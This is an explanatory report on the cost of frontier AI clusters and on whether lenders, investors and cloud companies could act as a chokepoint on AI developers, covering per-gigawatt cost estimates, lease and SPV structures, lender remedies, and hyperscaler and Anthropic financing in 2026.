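# Financing a Frontier AI Cluster: What It Costs, Who Pays, and Whether Funders Could Say No

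## What does owning an AI cluster involve, and what would make finance a chokepoint?

An AI cluster is a group of specialized chips wired together closely enough to work on a single computation. A frontier cluster is large enough to train models near the current state of the art, which takes at least tens of thousands of chips. Many AI developers rent clusters from cloud companies. Some are hyperscalers, very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centers around the world. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. A few developers run their own clusters.

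A cloud company can restrict the computing of a developer that rents from it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making this power part of AI regulation. Cloud companies already record who uses their machines and how heavily, for billing, so they could check whether customers were following the rules and restrict those that were not.

Cloud companies do cut customers off, sometimes by accident. On May 19, 2026, an automated process at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway regained access within minutes but needed about eight hours to restore its service (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). In September 2025, Microsoft deliberately disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after press reports that the unit was storing civilians' intercepted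 phone calls. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, gave Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance as the reason and did not mention unpaid bills. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called such powers private "kill switches".

A developer that runs its own machines has no account that a computing supplier could suspend. Heim and colleagues recognized this gap and argued that an AI company should not escape the rules by labeling its computing as internal. But the company would then be enforcing the rules on itself. A government can still act against it by law, but without a private computing supplier as an intermediary.

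Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the machines in a cluster typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. If the developer cannot find that money alone, lenders and investors might be able to refuse to provide it, much as a cloud company can refuse to provide computing power.

### What the money buys

Epoch AI's cost model covers a data center that a hyperscaler owns and operates. The builder needs land, a building, and a grid connection with substations, whose transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. It also needs a cooling system, which for the newest chips pumps liquid close to them. The building houses the servers that hold the chips and the network that connects the servers. Fiber-optic cable links the site to the outside world. Running costs include electricity, maintenance, staff, water and taxes.

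Engineers usually describe the size of a site by its IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone. Facility power is larger because it also includes cooling and power losses. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a site with one gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.14 gigawatts at full load.

The parts of a cluster wear out at different speeds, which matters to anyone lending against them. A building can outlast several generations of chips, but as a rule of thumb it accounts for only a quarter of the spending on a new data center, and the equipment inside accounts for the rest, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The parts can also have different owners. A property company may own the land and building, a utility the substation, and a leasing firm the chips, while the AI developer's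 own staff run the site.

### Three meanings of "owning"

A developer can "own" its cluster in at least three senses. It can hold legal title to the equipment. It can have physical control, meaning that its staff hold the keys and passwords and decide what the machines compute. Or the equipment can be free of other people's claims, so that nobody has the right to seize it over an unpaid debt. Here, an owned cluster is one that the developer physically controls and operates itself, whoever holds title or has a claim on it.

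A developer needs complete physical control of its systems to be beyond a cloud company's reach. Railway's own machines kept running throughout the outage, but they became unreachable because the software that directed traffic to them was hosted in Google's cloud.

A contract called a lease may legally be a loan, in which case the customer owns the equipment. ELFA, the American trade association for equipment leasing, lists separate tests for a lease in tax law, accounting and commercial law. The tax test determines who gets the tax benefits, the accounting test determines how the contract appears in the companies' financial statements, and the commercial-law test determines who owns the equipment and what happens in a bankruptcy. The answers can differ for the same contract, as the trade magazine Monitor Daily points out. Under New York's commercial code (*Lease Distinguished From Security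 Interest*, New York State Senate), a "lease" is a loan secured by the equipment if the customer cannot end it early and the term lasts at least as long as the equipment's remaining economic life, since the lessor would get nothing of value back.

A lender's claim on equipment can be as powerful as title. Section 9-609 of the same code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, lets a lender take the pledged equipment after a default, or leave it in place and make it unusable. The lender needs no court order if it acts without a breach of the peace, though it would probably want one if the data center were guarded. In principle, this also gives the lender the power to shut down a cluster, but only after a default, which the loan contract largely defines.

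### How one company might pay

Take an invented developer, Marlow, that wants a cluster costing $10 billion.

Marlow could sell new shares. If investors pay $2 billion for a tenth of the company, that money is equity, which Marlow never has to repay. The investors gain only if Marlow does well. The existing owners then hold a smaller share of the company, which limits how often they will want to sell more.

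It could borrow the other $8 billion and pledge the chips as collateral, which the lender may seize if Marlow does not pay. The interest rate is a benchmark, commonly SOFR (the overnight dollar rate), plus a spread for the risk. With a benchmark of 4 percent and a spread of 3 points, Marlow pays $560 million in interest in the first year. If the equipment arrives over many months, the lender may agree to the whole sum once and pay it out in stages, which is called a delayed-draw term loan. The contract will also contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping a minimum amount of cash in the bank. Breaking one gives the lender rights against Marlow even if every payment has arrived on time.

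Suppose two years later Marlow stops paying. It still owes $6 billion, and the chips sell for only $4 billion. If the debt has recourse, the lender can pursue Marlow itself for the remaining $2 billion, but if it is non-recourse, the lender bears that loss.

Marlow could lease the chips instead of buying them. A leasing firm would buy them and rent them to Marlow for, say, four years. The firm's profit would depend partly on the chips' residual value, which is what they are worth when the lease ends.

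Larger deals often combine these pieces in a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that holds particular assets and the debt raised against them. Marlow and some investment firms set one up and put in $2 billion of equity, with Marlow taking a minority stake. The SPV borrows $8 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Marlow, whose rent pays off the debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes hyperscalers doing this with data centers. The lenders are often private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of going through banks or public bond markets, and most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", since the long lease commits the hyperscaler to payments much as a debt would. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Meta was among the companies popularizing SPVs, and bankers told it that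 they were becoming the usual choice for AI data center deals. Some developers also lease chips this way, reportedly including xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Lenders to the vehicle care most about whether Marlow will keep paying rent. Rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and many insurers and pension funds prefer to lend to those in the upper part of the scale, called "investment grade." Marlow is young and loses money, so its promise to pay gives lenders little assurance. A stronger company can add a backstop, a promise to pay if Marlow does not, and the lenders then rely largely on that company's rating. The chipmaker itself may provide the backstop, which gains it a sale. This is a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier helps its customers buy its products.

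The table shows how the three meanings of ownership come apart.

| How Marlow gets its chips | Who holds title | Who runs the machines | Who else has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays cash | Marlow | Marlow | Nobody |
| Borrows against them | Marlow | Marlow | The lender, after a default |
| Leases them from a leasing firm | The leasing firm | Marlow | The leasing firm, at the end of the lease or after a default |
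| Leases them through an SPV | The SPV | Marlow | The SPV, and its lenders behind it |
| Rents from a cloud company | The cloud company or its financiers | The cloud company | The cloud company, which can suspend the account |

In every row but the last, Marlow has an owned cluster.

### Five conditions for a chokepoint

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, counts control over finance as a form of structural power, the ability to set the terms on which others act. In his framework, finance makes infrastructure possible, and infrastructure shapes what AI systems can do. He proposes this as a concept but does not test it, and whether funders have such power over a particular developer depends on the case.

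A chokepoint is a step that an actor cannot avoid and that others can close in time to stop it. For finance to be one, five things have to hold together:

1. The developer needs outside money.
2. Few funders could supply it, or those who could act together.
3. The funders can see what the cluster is for.
4. They are willing to refuse, and legally free to.
5. The refusal comes in time, and no other funder replaces the money.

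A company can build an expensive cluster without needing outside money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars before long, and concluded that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the sums that would follow. Regulators would then need to watch only the largest technology companies and their partners. That short list helps regulators, but it may give lenders no leverage, because the companies on it are the ones best able to fund themselves. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had historically carried much less debt than other American firms and had paid for much of their investment out of their own cash flow. They now borrow more, as spending outgrows that cash, but lenders could stop them only if they couldn't keep building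 without the debt.

The number of possible funders counts against finance as a chokepoint. Heim and colleagues, who modeled their scheme on the checks that banks run on customers, noted that the cloud companies able to support frontier AI are far fewer than banks. Private credit funds add to the number of possible lenders. They manage over $2.2 trillion, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who estimate that about a fifth of the funds already lend to AI-related companies. Few of them could lend $10 billion alone, so the relevant count for a frontier cluster is smaller than the total, but lenders can also share a large loan.

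A lender starts with less information about how a cluster will be used than a cloud company has. Heim and colleagues thought that a cloud company could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer was training a large model, and how much computing it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not check what data went into the training or which safety tests the customer had run. Microsoft hosted the Israeli unit's files, but its review used only its own business records, and Smith credited the press with information that Microsoft could not access. A lender has a site plan, a chip order, a revenue forecast and the name of a tenant, which need not show what the chips will train. It can ask for more before signing, since the borrower wants the money.

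A lender that knows exactly what a cluster is for may still finance it because the loan looks good. It may also not be free to refuse, because it has signed a commitment to pay out later stages of a loan or because it manages other people's money and owes them a return. Lenders that agree among themselves to turn a developer away may face problems under competition law.

Funders would also have to act quickly. Quartz (2026), citing Epoch AI's research, reported in May that five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to come online during the year, and that xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to that size in 12 months. A funder who took a year to develop concerns would be too late there. Money already lent is difficult to recall. BIS found that most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, and a bondholder can sell the bond but cannot get the money back from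 the company early. Even a timely refusal can fail if someone else agrees to provide what was refused. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the Israeli unit planned to move its data from Microsoft's servers to Amazon's cloud, as CBS News reported; neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to *The Guardian*'s request for comment. Money is easier to replace than a cloud service because the borrower has no data to move.

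### Credit refusals and safety refusals

Lenders turn borrowers away every day, almost always because they doubt they will be repaid. AI clusters give them plenty of grounds for this kind of credit refusal. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data center may stop being useful before its financing term ends, because new chips arrive or demand moves elsewhere. The paper compares this to the fiber-optic networks of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but were often financed with the wrong debt at the wrong time. Aldasoro and colleagues add the risks of construction delays, trouble getting power, and dependence on a few tenants.

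In a safety refusal, by contrast, the lender expects to be repaid but still says no because it objects to what the AI might do. Microsoft's decision was of this type, though it withheld a cloud service and its objection was to surveillance.

Credit refusals and safety refusals stop different developers, because a careful start-up with little revenue is a worse credit risk than a rich company that is reckless about safety. A higher spread, more collateral or a backstop from a stronger company can turn a credit refusal into a loan, but none of these makes the AI any safer. Loan prices give little sign that lenders charge more for danger. Aldasoro and colleagues found average spreads of 6.2 percentage points on private credit loans to AI-related companies, against 6.1 for other borrowers. That is weak evidence about frontier developers, because the AI-related group also includes big-data and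 cloud businesses and its average loan was only $169 million.

In practice, the two kinds of refusal can overlap. If a lender thinks a dangerous model will bring lawsuits, a government shutdown or a loss of customers, the danger becomes a reason to doubt repayment, and an ordinary credit officer will take it into account. But the officer will count only the harm that comes back to the borrower, and only up to the size of the loan, since a lender can lose no more than it lent. Harm to everyone else doesn't count unless a law or a court makes the developer pay for it. When a lender gives no reason for refusing, its response to a backstop from a company with a top credit rating will often show which kind of refusal it was, because the backstop greatly reduces the repayment risk but doesn't address an objection to the AI.

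## How much does a frontier-scale cluster cost?

A cluster of 100,000 current chips costs about $8 billion including its building, and the largest site now running costs about $47 billion. Both figures are rough. Published estimates for a single gigawatt range from $35 billion to $60 billion, partly because estimators price different chips and partly because they do not all define a gigawatt the same way.

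### The price of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a whole data center site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with about $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its data center database, now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

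The price probably hasn't fallen. The old and new figures look like the same estimate, one per unit of server power and the other per unit of IT power. Server power is what the AI servers draw. IT power also includes the computing equipment around them, which draws another 14 percent in Epoch AI's model. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, and dividing its two parts the same way gives $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion.

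Bernstein, a brokerage, based its estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt on the cost of a single rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Investing.com, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). A rack costs about $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for the physical infrastructure that houses, powers and cools it. AI chips make up 39 percent of the total, networking about 13 percent, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third.

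On an earnings call in 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later chips, which would cost more per rack and per gigawatt. Nvidia also sells the most expensive part of the cluster, so it gains if investors expect high revenue per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has elsewhere put the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

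Foxconn, which builds AI servers, estimates that a site using one of those later generations, Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. The whole site would cost about $13.2 million per rack, more than twice Bernstein's figure. But a Vera Rubin rack uses roughly 280 kilowatts, compared with 170 for Bernstein's, so fewer fit into a gigawatt and the cost per gigawatt rises by only about a third.

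In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) of Goldman Sachs assumed $80,500 for each Vera Rubin chip with its share of the server, 3 kilowatts per chip, $15 million per megawatt of building and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. Those inputs come to about $45 billion per gigawatt. Lee and Greenbaum add that buildings for the next generation increasingly cost $15–20 million per megawatt, compared with about $10 million for an ordinary cloud data center. At $20 million per megawatt, the total would be about $50 billion, the bottom of Nvidia's range.

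Epoch AI has found that the price per watt of AI chips has barely changed over time, so it uses the same price per watt for every generation. If Foxconn and Goldman Sachs are right about Vera Rubin, that figure will be too low for sites that open with the new chips.

The estimates also differ in what they include. Epoch AI's yearly cost model assumes that the site takes all its electricity from the grid, while Lee and Greenbaum include the cost of new power supply. Bernstein allocates about 6 percent to generators and turbines. Bernstein also estimates that racks built around custom chips, which usually carry a lower profit margin than Nvidia's, would cut its total by about 19 percent, to roughly $28 billion per gigawatt.

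Cost estimates can be checked against the debt raised for deals made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Separate lenders put up about $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. Per gigawatt, that is at most $34.5 billion of debt for the TPUs and about $10.6 billion for the buildings, or some $45 billion together. Debt for the buildings ranged from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion. Total costs could be higher, since owners often add their own money.

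### IT power or facility power?

A gigawatt of facility power supports a smaller cluster than a gigawatt of IT power, because facility power also covers cooling and losses. Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's site needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak and that other companies' sites need 1.4 times. Its yearly cost model uses an average ratio of 1.14, which is lower because the peak figures have to cover hot days, when cooling takes more power.

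At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a hyperscaler's site with one gigawatt of facility power holds 833 megawatts of computing equipment and costs about $32 billion. Another company's site with the same facility power holds 714 megawatts and costs about $27 billion. A lender who confuses facility power with IT power could misjudge the cost of a one-gigawatt site by $6 billion to $11 billion.

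The same ambiguity affects the comparison between Bernstein and Epoch AI. Bernstein priced a gigawatt of "data center capacity", which could mean IT power or facility power. Its $35 billion is 8 percent below Epoch AI's estimate if it means IT power, and at least 10 percent above if it means facility power. The rack count suggests facility power. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks, or one for every 169 kilowatts. Figures for a Norwegian site with the same generation of chips, in a copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia publishes, work out to about 150 kilowatts of IT power for every 72 chips. The remaining 19 kilowatts would be a plausible allowance for cooling and losses.

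### Three sizes

Bernstein's $5.9 million per rack comes to about $82,000 per chip. The chip itself costs about $32,000. The rest of the server and the network bring the computing hardware to $47,000, and the building, power and cooling add $35,000.

Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt works better for the largest site, since its researchers estimate power from satellite images of cooling equipment and from permits. Epoch AI's database listed Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1,246 megawatts of IT power in late November 2026.

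| Cluster | Rough total | Computing hardware | Building, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 B200 chips | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 100,000 B200 chips | $8.2 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW | $47 billion | $32 billion | $15 billion |

These calculations are rough. The 10,000-chip cluster is too small to count as a frontier cluster today, and its owner would probably pay more per chip than a company ordering a gigawatt's worth. For comparison, the Australian company Firmus announced a small site in Melbourne with 18,400 of the later B300 chips. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $1.55 billion, or about $84,000 per chip, according to Globaia's copy of the data. That is close to Bernstein's number, but Epoch AI calculated the cost from the site's power, so the match shows only that two models agree.

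The figure for Colossus 2 is more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in early November, listed the site at 946 megawatts, which would cost about $36 billion. Epoch AI says about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1,246 megawatts, that means a cost of roughly $34 billion to $66 billion, not counting any error in the price per gigawatt.

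An owner may not need the whole sum at once, because large sites open in stages over months or years. Epoch AI's totals describe the capital needed to have a site running, whether or not the owner has paid for it yet.

### What a year of ownership costs

The largest yearly cost is depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 chip used for five years, which costs its owner $10,000 a year. Accountants usually spread the cost of a data center building over about 20 years, but AI chips are useful for perhaps four to six.

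The example of Marlow, the invented developer with the $10 billion cluster, shows how much depends on that lifespan. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 billion buys about 263 megawatts of IT power, with $6.8 billion spent on computing hardware and $3.2 billion on the site. Marlow has borrowed $8 billion at 7 percent interest.

| Marlow's costs in the first year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
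|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of the computing hardware | $1.37 billion | $2.28 billion |
| Depreciation of the site, over 20 years | $0.16 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Electricity | $0.16 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Interest | $0.56 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Total | $2.25 billion | $3.16 billion |

If the chips last two years less, the annual cost rises by about $900 million, or 40 percent. The table leaves out maintenance, taxes, staff and any return for Marlow's shareholders.

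Epoch AI's yearly model includes those costs but treats capital differently, multiplying the price of the equipment and facility by a "capital recovery factor". This is the fixed yearly payment per dollar spent that would both repay the dollar and give investors their return. With a return r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks, which is what a five-year life and a return of about 6.4 percent would produce, and 0.13 for the facility. The total is $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of IT power, rising to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falling to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. For a site of Marlow's size, the central figure is $2.2 billion a year, close to the simpler sum.

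Electricity costs much less than the chips. Foxconn and Bernstein both estimate the power bill at $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt. At Bernstein's assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that figure implies that the site runs at full power all year. Epoch AI assumes an industrial price of 8.34 cents and equipment running at 71 percent of capacity on average, which comes to about $0.6 billion. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible. Foxconn expects depreciation to be six times the power bill, or about $7.8 billion a year, which would write off the racks alone in a little over four years.

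Nobody yet knows how long the chips will be worth running. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, and a working chip can lose its value when a newer one does the same job for much less. Lee and Greenbaum say that many analysts therefore doubt depreciation schedules of four to six years, but that Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still rent at prices that suggest useful lives of at least five or six years. Those prices may reflect today's shortage of computing power, in which case they could fall when supply catches up.

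The problem is stricter for a frontier developer, because chips that can still answer customers' questions may be too slow to train its next model. It can move them to other work or rent them out, but it still has to find money for new ones. A short life also hurts the lender. Suppose Marlow's lender expects the chips to be useful for five years and they last three. After three years the computing hardware would still be worth $2.7 billion in the accounts, but hardly anyone would want to buy it. If the contracts meant to repay the loan ended before it was paid off, the lender would have little from which to recover its money.

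### The cluster and the training run

Estimates of the cost of training a model usually include only the share of the hardware's life that the model used, but people often quote them as if they were the cost of the machines. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) multiplied the hours that the chips ran by their depreciated hourly cost, added 23 percent for the network, and added the cost of energy. By this method, the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

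Training one model on all 100,000 chips for 90 days would use up about 5 percent of the computing hardware's life, assuming it lasts five years. That share is worth about $230 million. The building's share adds about $40 million, and electricity, at Epoch AI's price, adds about another $40 million. The run costs a little over $300 million, compared with $8.2 billion for the cluster. This leaves out experiments before the run, failed attempts and the researchers' pay.

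*The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI's database of models, put the cost of the most expensive known run in July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are very uncertain. By that measure, runs are still far from costing the tens of billions that Belfield forecast in 2024. Belfield also expected that by 2030 a single run could need a five-gigawatt site and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. That looks more plausible, because five gigawatts of IT power would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's current rate.

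A developer that rents can pay for only its 90 days, plus the cloud company's margin. An owner has to finance the whole $8.2 billion before the first run starts, then keep the machines busy for years by training other models, serving customers or renting out spare capacity. Even the largest sites have multiple users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Rent from other developers makes a large site easier to pay for, but leaves the owner less capacity for its own training.

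The cost of a training run is therefore a poor guide to how much outside money a cluster's owner needs. A company that can raise $300 million might still be unable to borrow $8 billion, and lenders would have far more influence over the larger sum.

### How fast the entry price is rising

The record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

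If the cost per gigawatt stays the same, the cost of the largest site also doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. That would be faster than the longer trend Epoch AI found, in which the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9 times a year since 2019. According to Epoch AI, the most expensive in June 2022 was a $200 million government machine, and in June 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than $7 billion of hardware.

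In September 2024, Colossus 1 became the largest cluster, with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit for comparing clusters. At Epoch AI's current rate, a site with that many H100s would cost about $6 billion. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million and costs about $47 billion, so the price of the largest site has risen eightfold in a little over two years. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, Colossus 1's computing power would cost only about $3.3 billion, which matters for developers willing to stay behind the frontier.

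The cost of matching the largest cluster depends on whether the trend continues. Marlow's $10 billion would buy about a fifth of Colossus 2 today. If the record cost doubles again in ten months, the largest site will cost about $95 billion by autumn 2027, and $10 billion will buy about a tenth of it.

Epoch AI's data on planned sites suggest slower growth. In its November 2026 ranking, the largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would cost about $86 billion, roughly 1.8 times as much as Colossus 2 a year and a half earlier. The ranking includes only sites where construction has started, so it could be missing a larger one that begins in the next few months. Schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater project to be fully running by September 2027.

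## How much can owners pay from profits and share sales?

The largest technology companies can still pay for most of their data centers from earnings, but in the third quarter of 2026 five of them together spent more than their businesses brought in. Developers without such earnings sell shares. Anthropic raised about $228 billion that way in 2026, roughly a quarter of its spending commitments, which are mostly for computing.

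### Companies that pay from profits

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests in anything. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what it spends on buildings and equipment. If capex is larger than operating cash flow, the company has to cover the difference by using its savings, borrowing or selling shares.

In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared operating cash flow and capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using the companies' quarterly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). She fitted growth trends from spring 2023 to early 2026 and found that operating cash flow was growing by about 23 percent a year and capex by about 70 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though this was not a full forecast. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date could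 shift the estimate to anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter.

Capex overtook operating cash flow in the third quarter. The only five-company total for that quarter alone comes from Binance Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, as reported in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. It puts capex at $230 billion and operating cash flow at $199 billion. The source is weak, but its figures fit the totals for the first nine months of the year that Murugaboopathy (2026) compiled for Reuters. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* gives those totals as $556.9 billion of capex and $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. Together, the figures imply a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year and a deficit of about $31 billion in the third quarter. The nine-month deficit was the first in data going back to 2011.

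Alphabet and Meta ran cash deficits earlier than Epoch AI's trends suggested. Those trends had Alphabet's deficits starting in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028. Financial Times figures for the third quarter of 2026, reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, show deficits of $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, Meta's first since it went public in 2012. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. One quarter may not reflect the full year, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

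The companies first freed up cash by cutting share buybacks. Murugaboopathy found that they spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta stopped entirely, and Microsoft accounts for nearly all the remaining buybacks, so the companies have little more to save this way. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, while Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the five companies had issued $255 billion of new shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

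The companies depend on outside money less than these large sums suggest. In the third quarter, operating cash flow covered about 86 percent of capex. If every lender and investor had refused, the five companies together could have kept building at close to that pace by suspending dividends, without touching their savings. Amazon would have been hit hardest, because it generated $42.4 billion and spent $75.9 billion. But the cash it generated in those three months nearly equals the price of Colossus 2, so it could afford a frontier cluster without a loan if it spent less on its warehouses and ordinary cloud business.

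Epoch AI's measure counts only cash paid for property and equipment, so it leaves out new finance leases, which need little cash at signing. The deficit alone therefore understates the companies' future bills, and a refusal to finance new leases would slow the companies further.

### Developers that sell shares

Anthropic has no older business to pay for its computing, but its customers already pay for much of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing, of which only $2.4 billion went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

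Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It was close to breaking even, so it had no profit to spend on expansion. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but Observer attributes about $94.3 billion of that to a non-cash accounting charge, which rose with the value of notes that holders can convert into Anthropic shares and of similar instruments.

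Anthropic therefore pays for growth by selling shares. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its Series H, a private funding round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors received about 6.7 percent of the company. Hyperscalers had already promised $15 billion of the round, so $50 billion was newly committed.

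OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a news-summary site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the valuation as $730 billion, which excludes the new money.

Anthropic then sold shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share on November 18. The sale of 980 million shares was worth $81.3 billion, but some of those shares belonged to existing holders, who kept the proceeds. The underwriters, the banks running the sale, also used their full option to buy 147 million more shares from Anthropic at the same price. Separately, seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement. The table combines the final count from Anthropic (2026) with the split at pricing from Souissi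 (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic*.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Buyers paid | Anthropic received | Selling holders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering as priced | 980 million | $81.3 billion | $79.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion | None |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion | $26.0 billion | None |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | $117.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

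After fees, Anthropic received about $117 billion. Souissi counts $45.2 billion from an earlier round, Series G, and $65.2 billion from Series H. Including the offering, the option and the placement, Anthropic raised about $228 billion by selling shares during the year.

One investor refusing to take part would probably have made no difference. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and there was enough demand to sell 19 percent more at a higher price.

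SpaceX, whose AI unit runs Colossus 2, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June, according to Observer. That was a record for five months, but it was less than the $88.1 billion SpaceX planned to invest in 2026. Finance.ua puts its 2027 plan for the Colossus sites at $278 billion. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX's AI unit about $3.1 billion a month in rent, or $37 billion a year, once it has all the capacity it ordered. That is about an eighth of the 2027 plan, so most of the money would have to come from SpaceX's other businesses, lenders or further share sales.

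### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases as of September 30, 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of that by the end of September 2027 and the rest over the years through 2045.

Souissi finds that the roughly $216 billion Anthropic raised in 2026, before the underwriters' option, equals 24 percent of the $900.9 billion it has committed. Investors will not have to cover the whole difference, because the bills are spread over many years and customers will pay part of them. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, and in the third quarter computing and infrastructure took 58 percent of revenue. If both figures held for a year, customers would cover about $47 billion of the $70.7 billion, and Anthropic would need to take the other $24 billion from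 its cash.

Later years are harder to cover. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, which is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate. Unless its revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will have to sell more shares, borrow, or get out of some contracts.

Press reports have given several lower totals. They count different things:

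- **$518 billion.** Reuters took this from a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. As CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* shows, it covered six partners. Anthropic has since raised its commitment to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to at least $44.9 billion and its possible spending with SpaceX from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.
- **$542–567 billion.** Fortune's range, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* repeats, adds $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125–150 billion of capacity due in 2028–2031.
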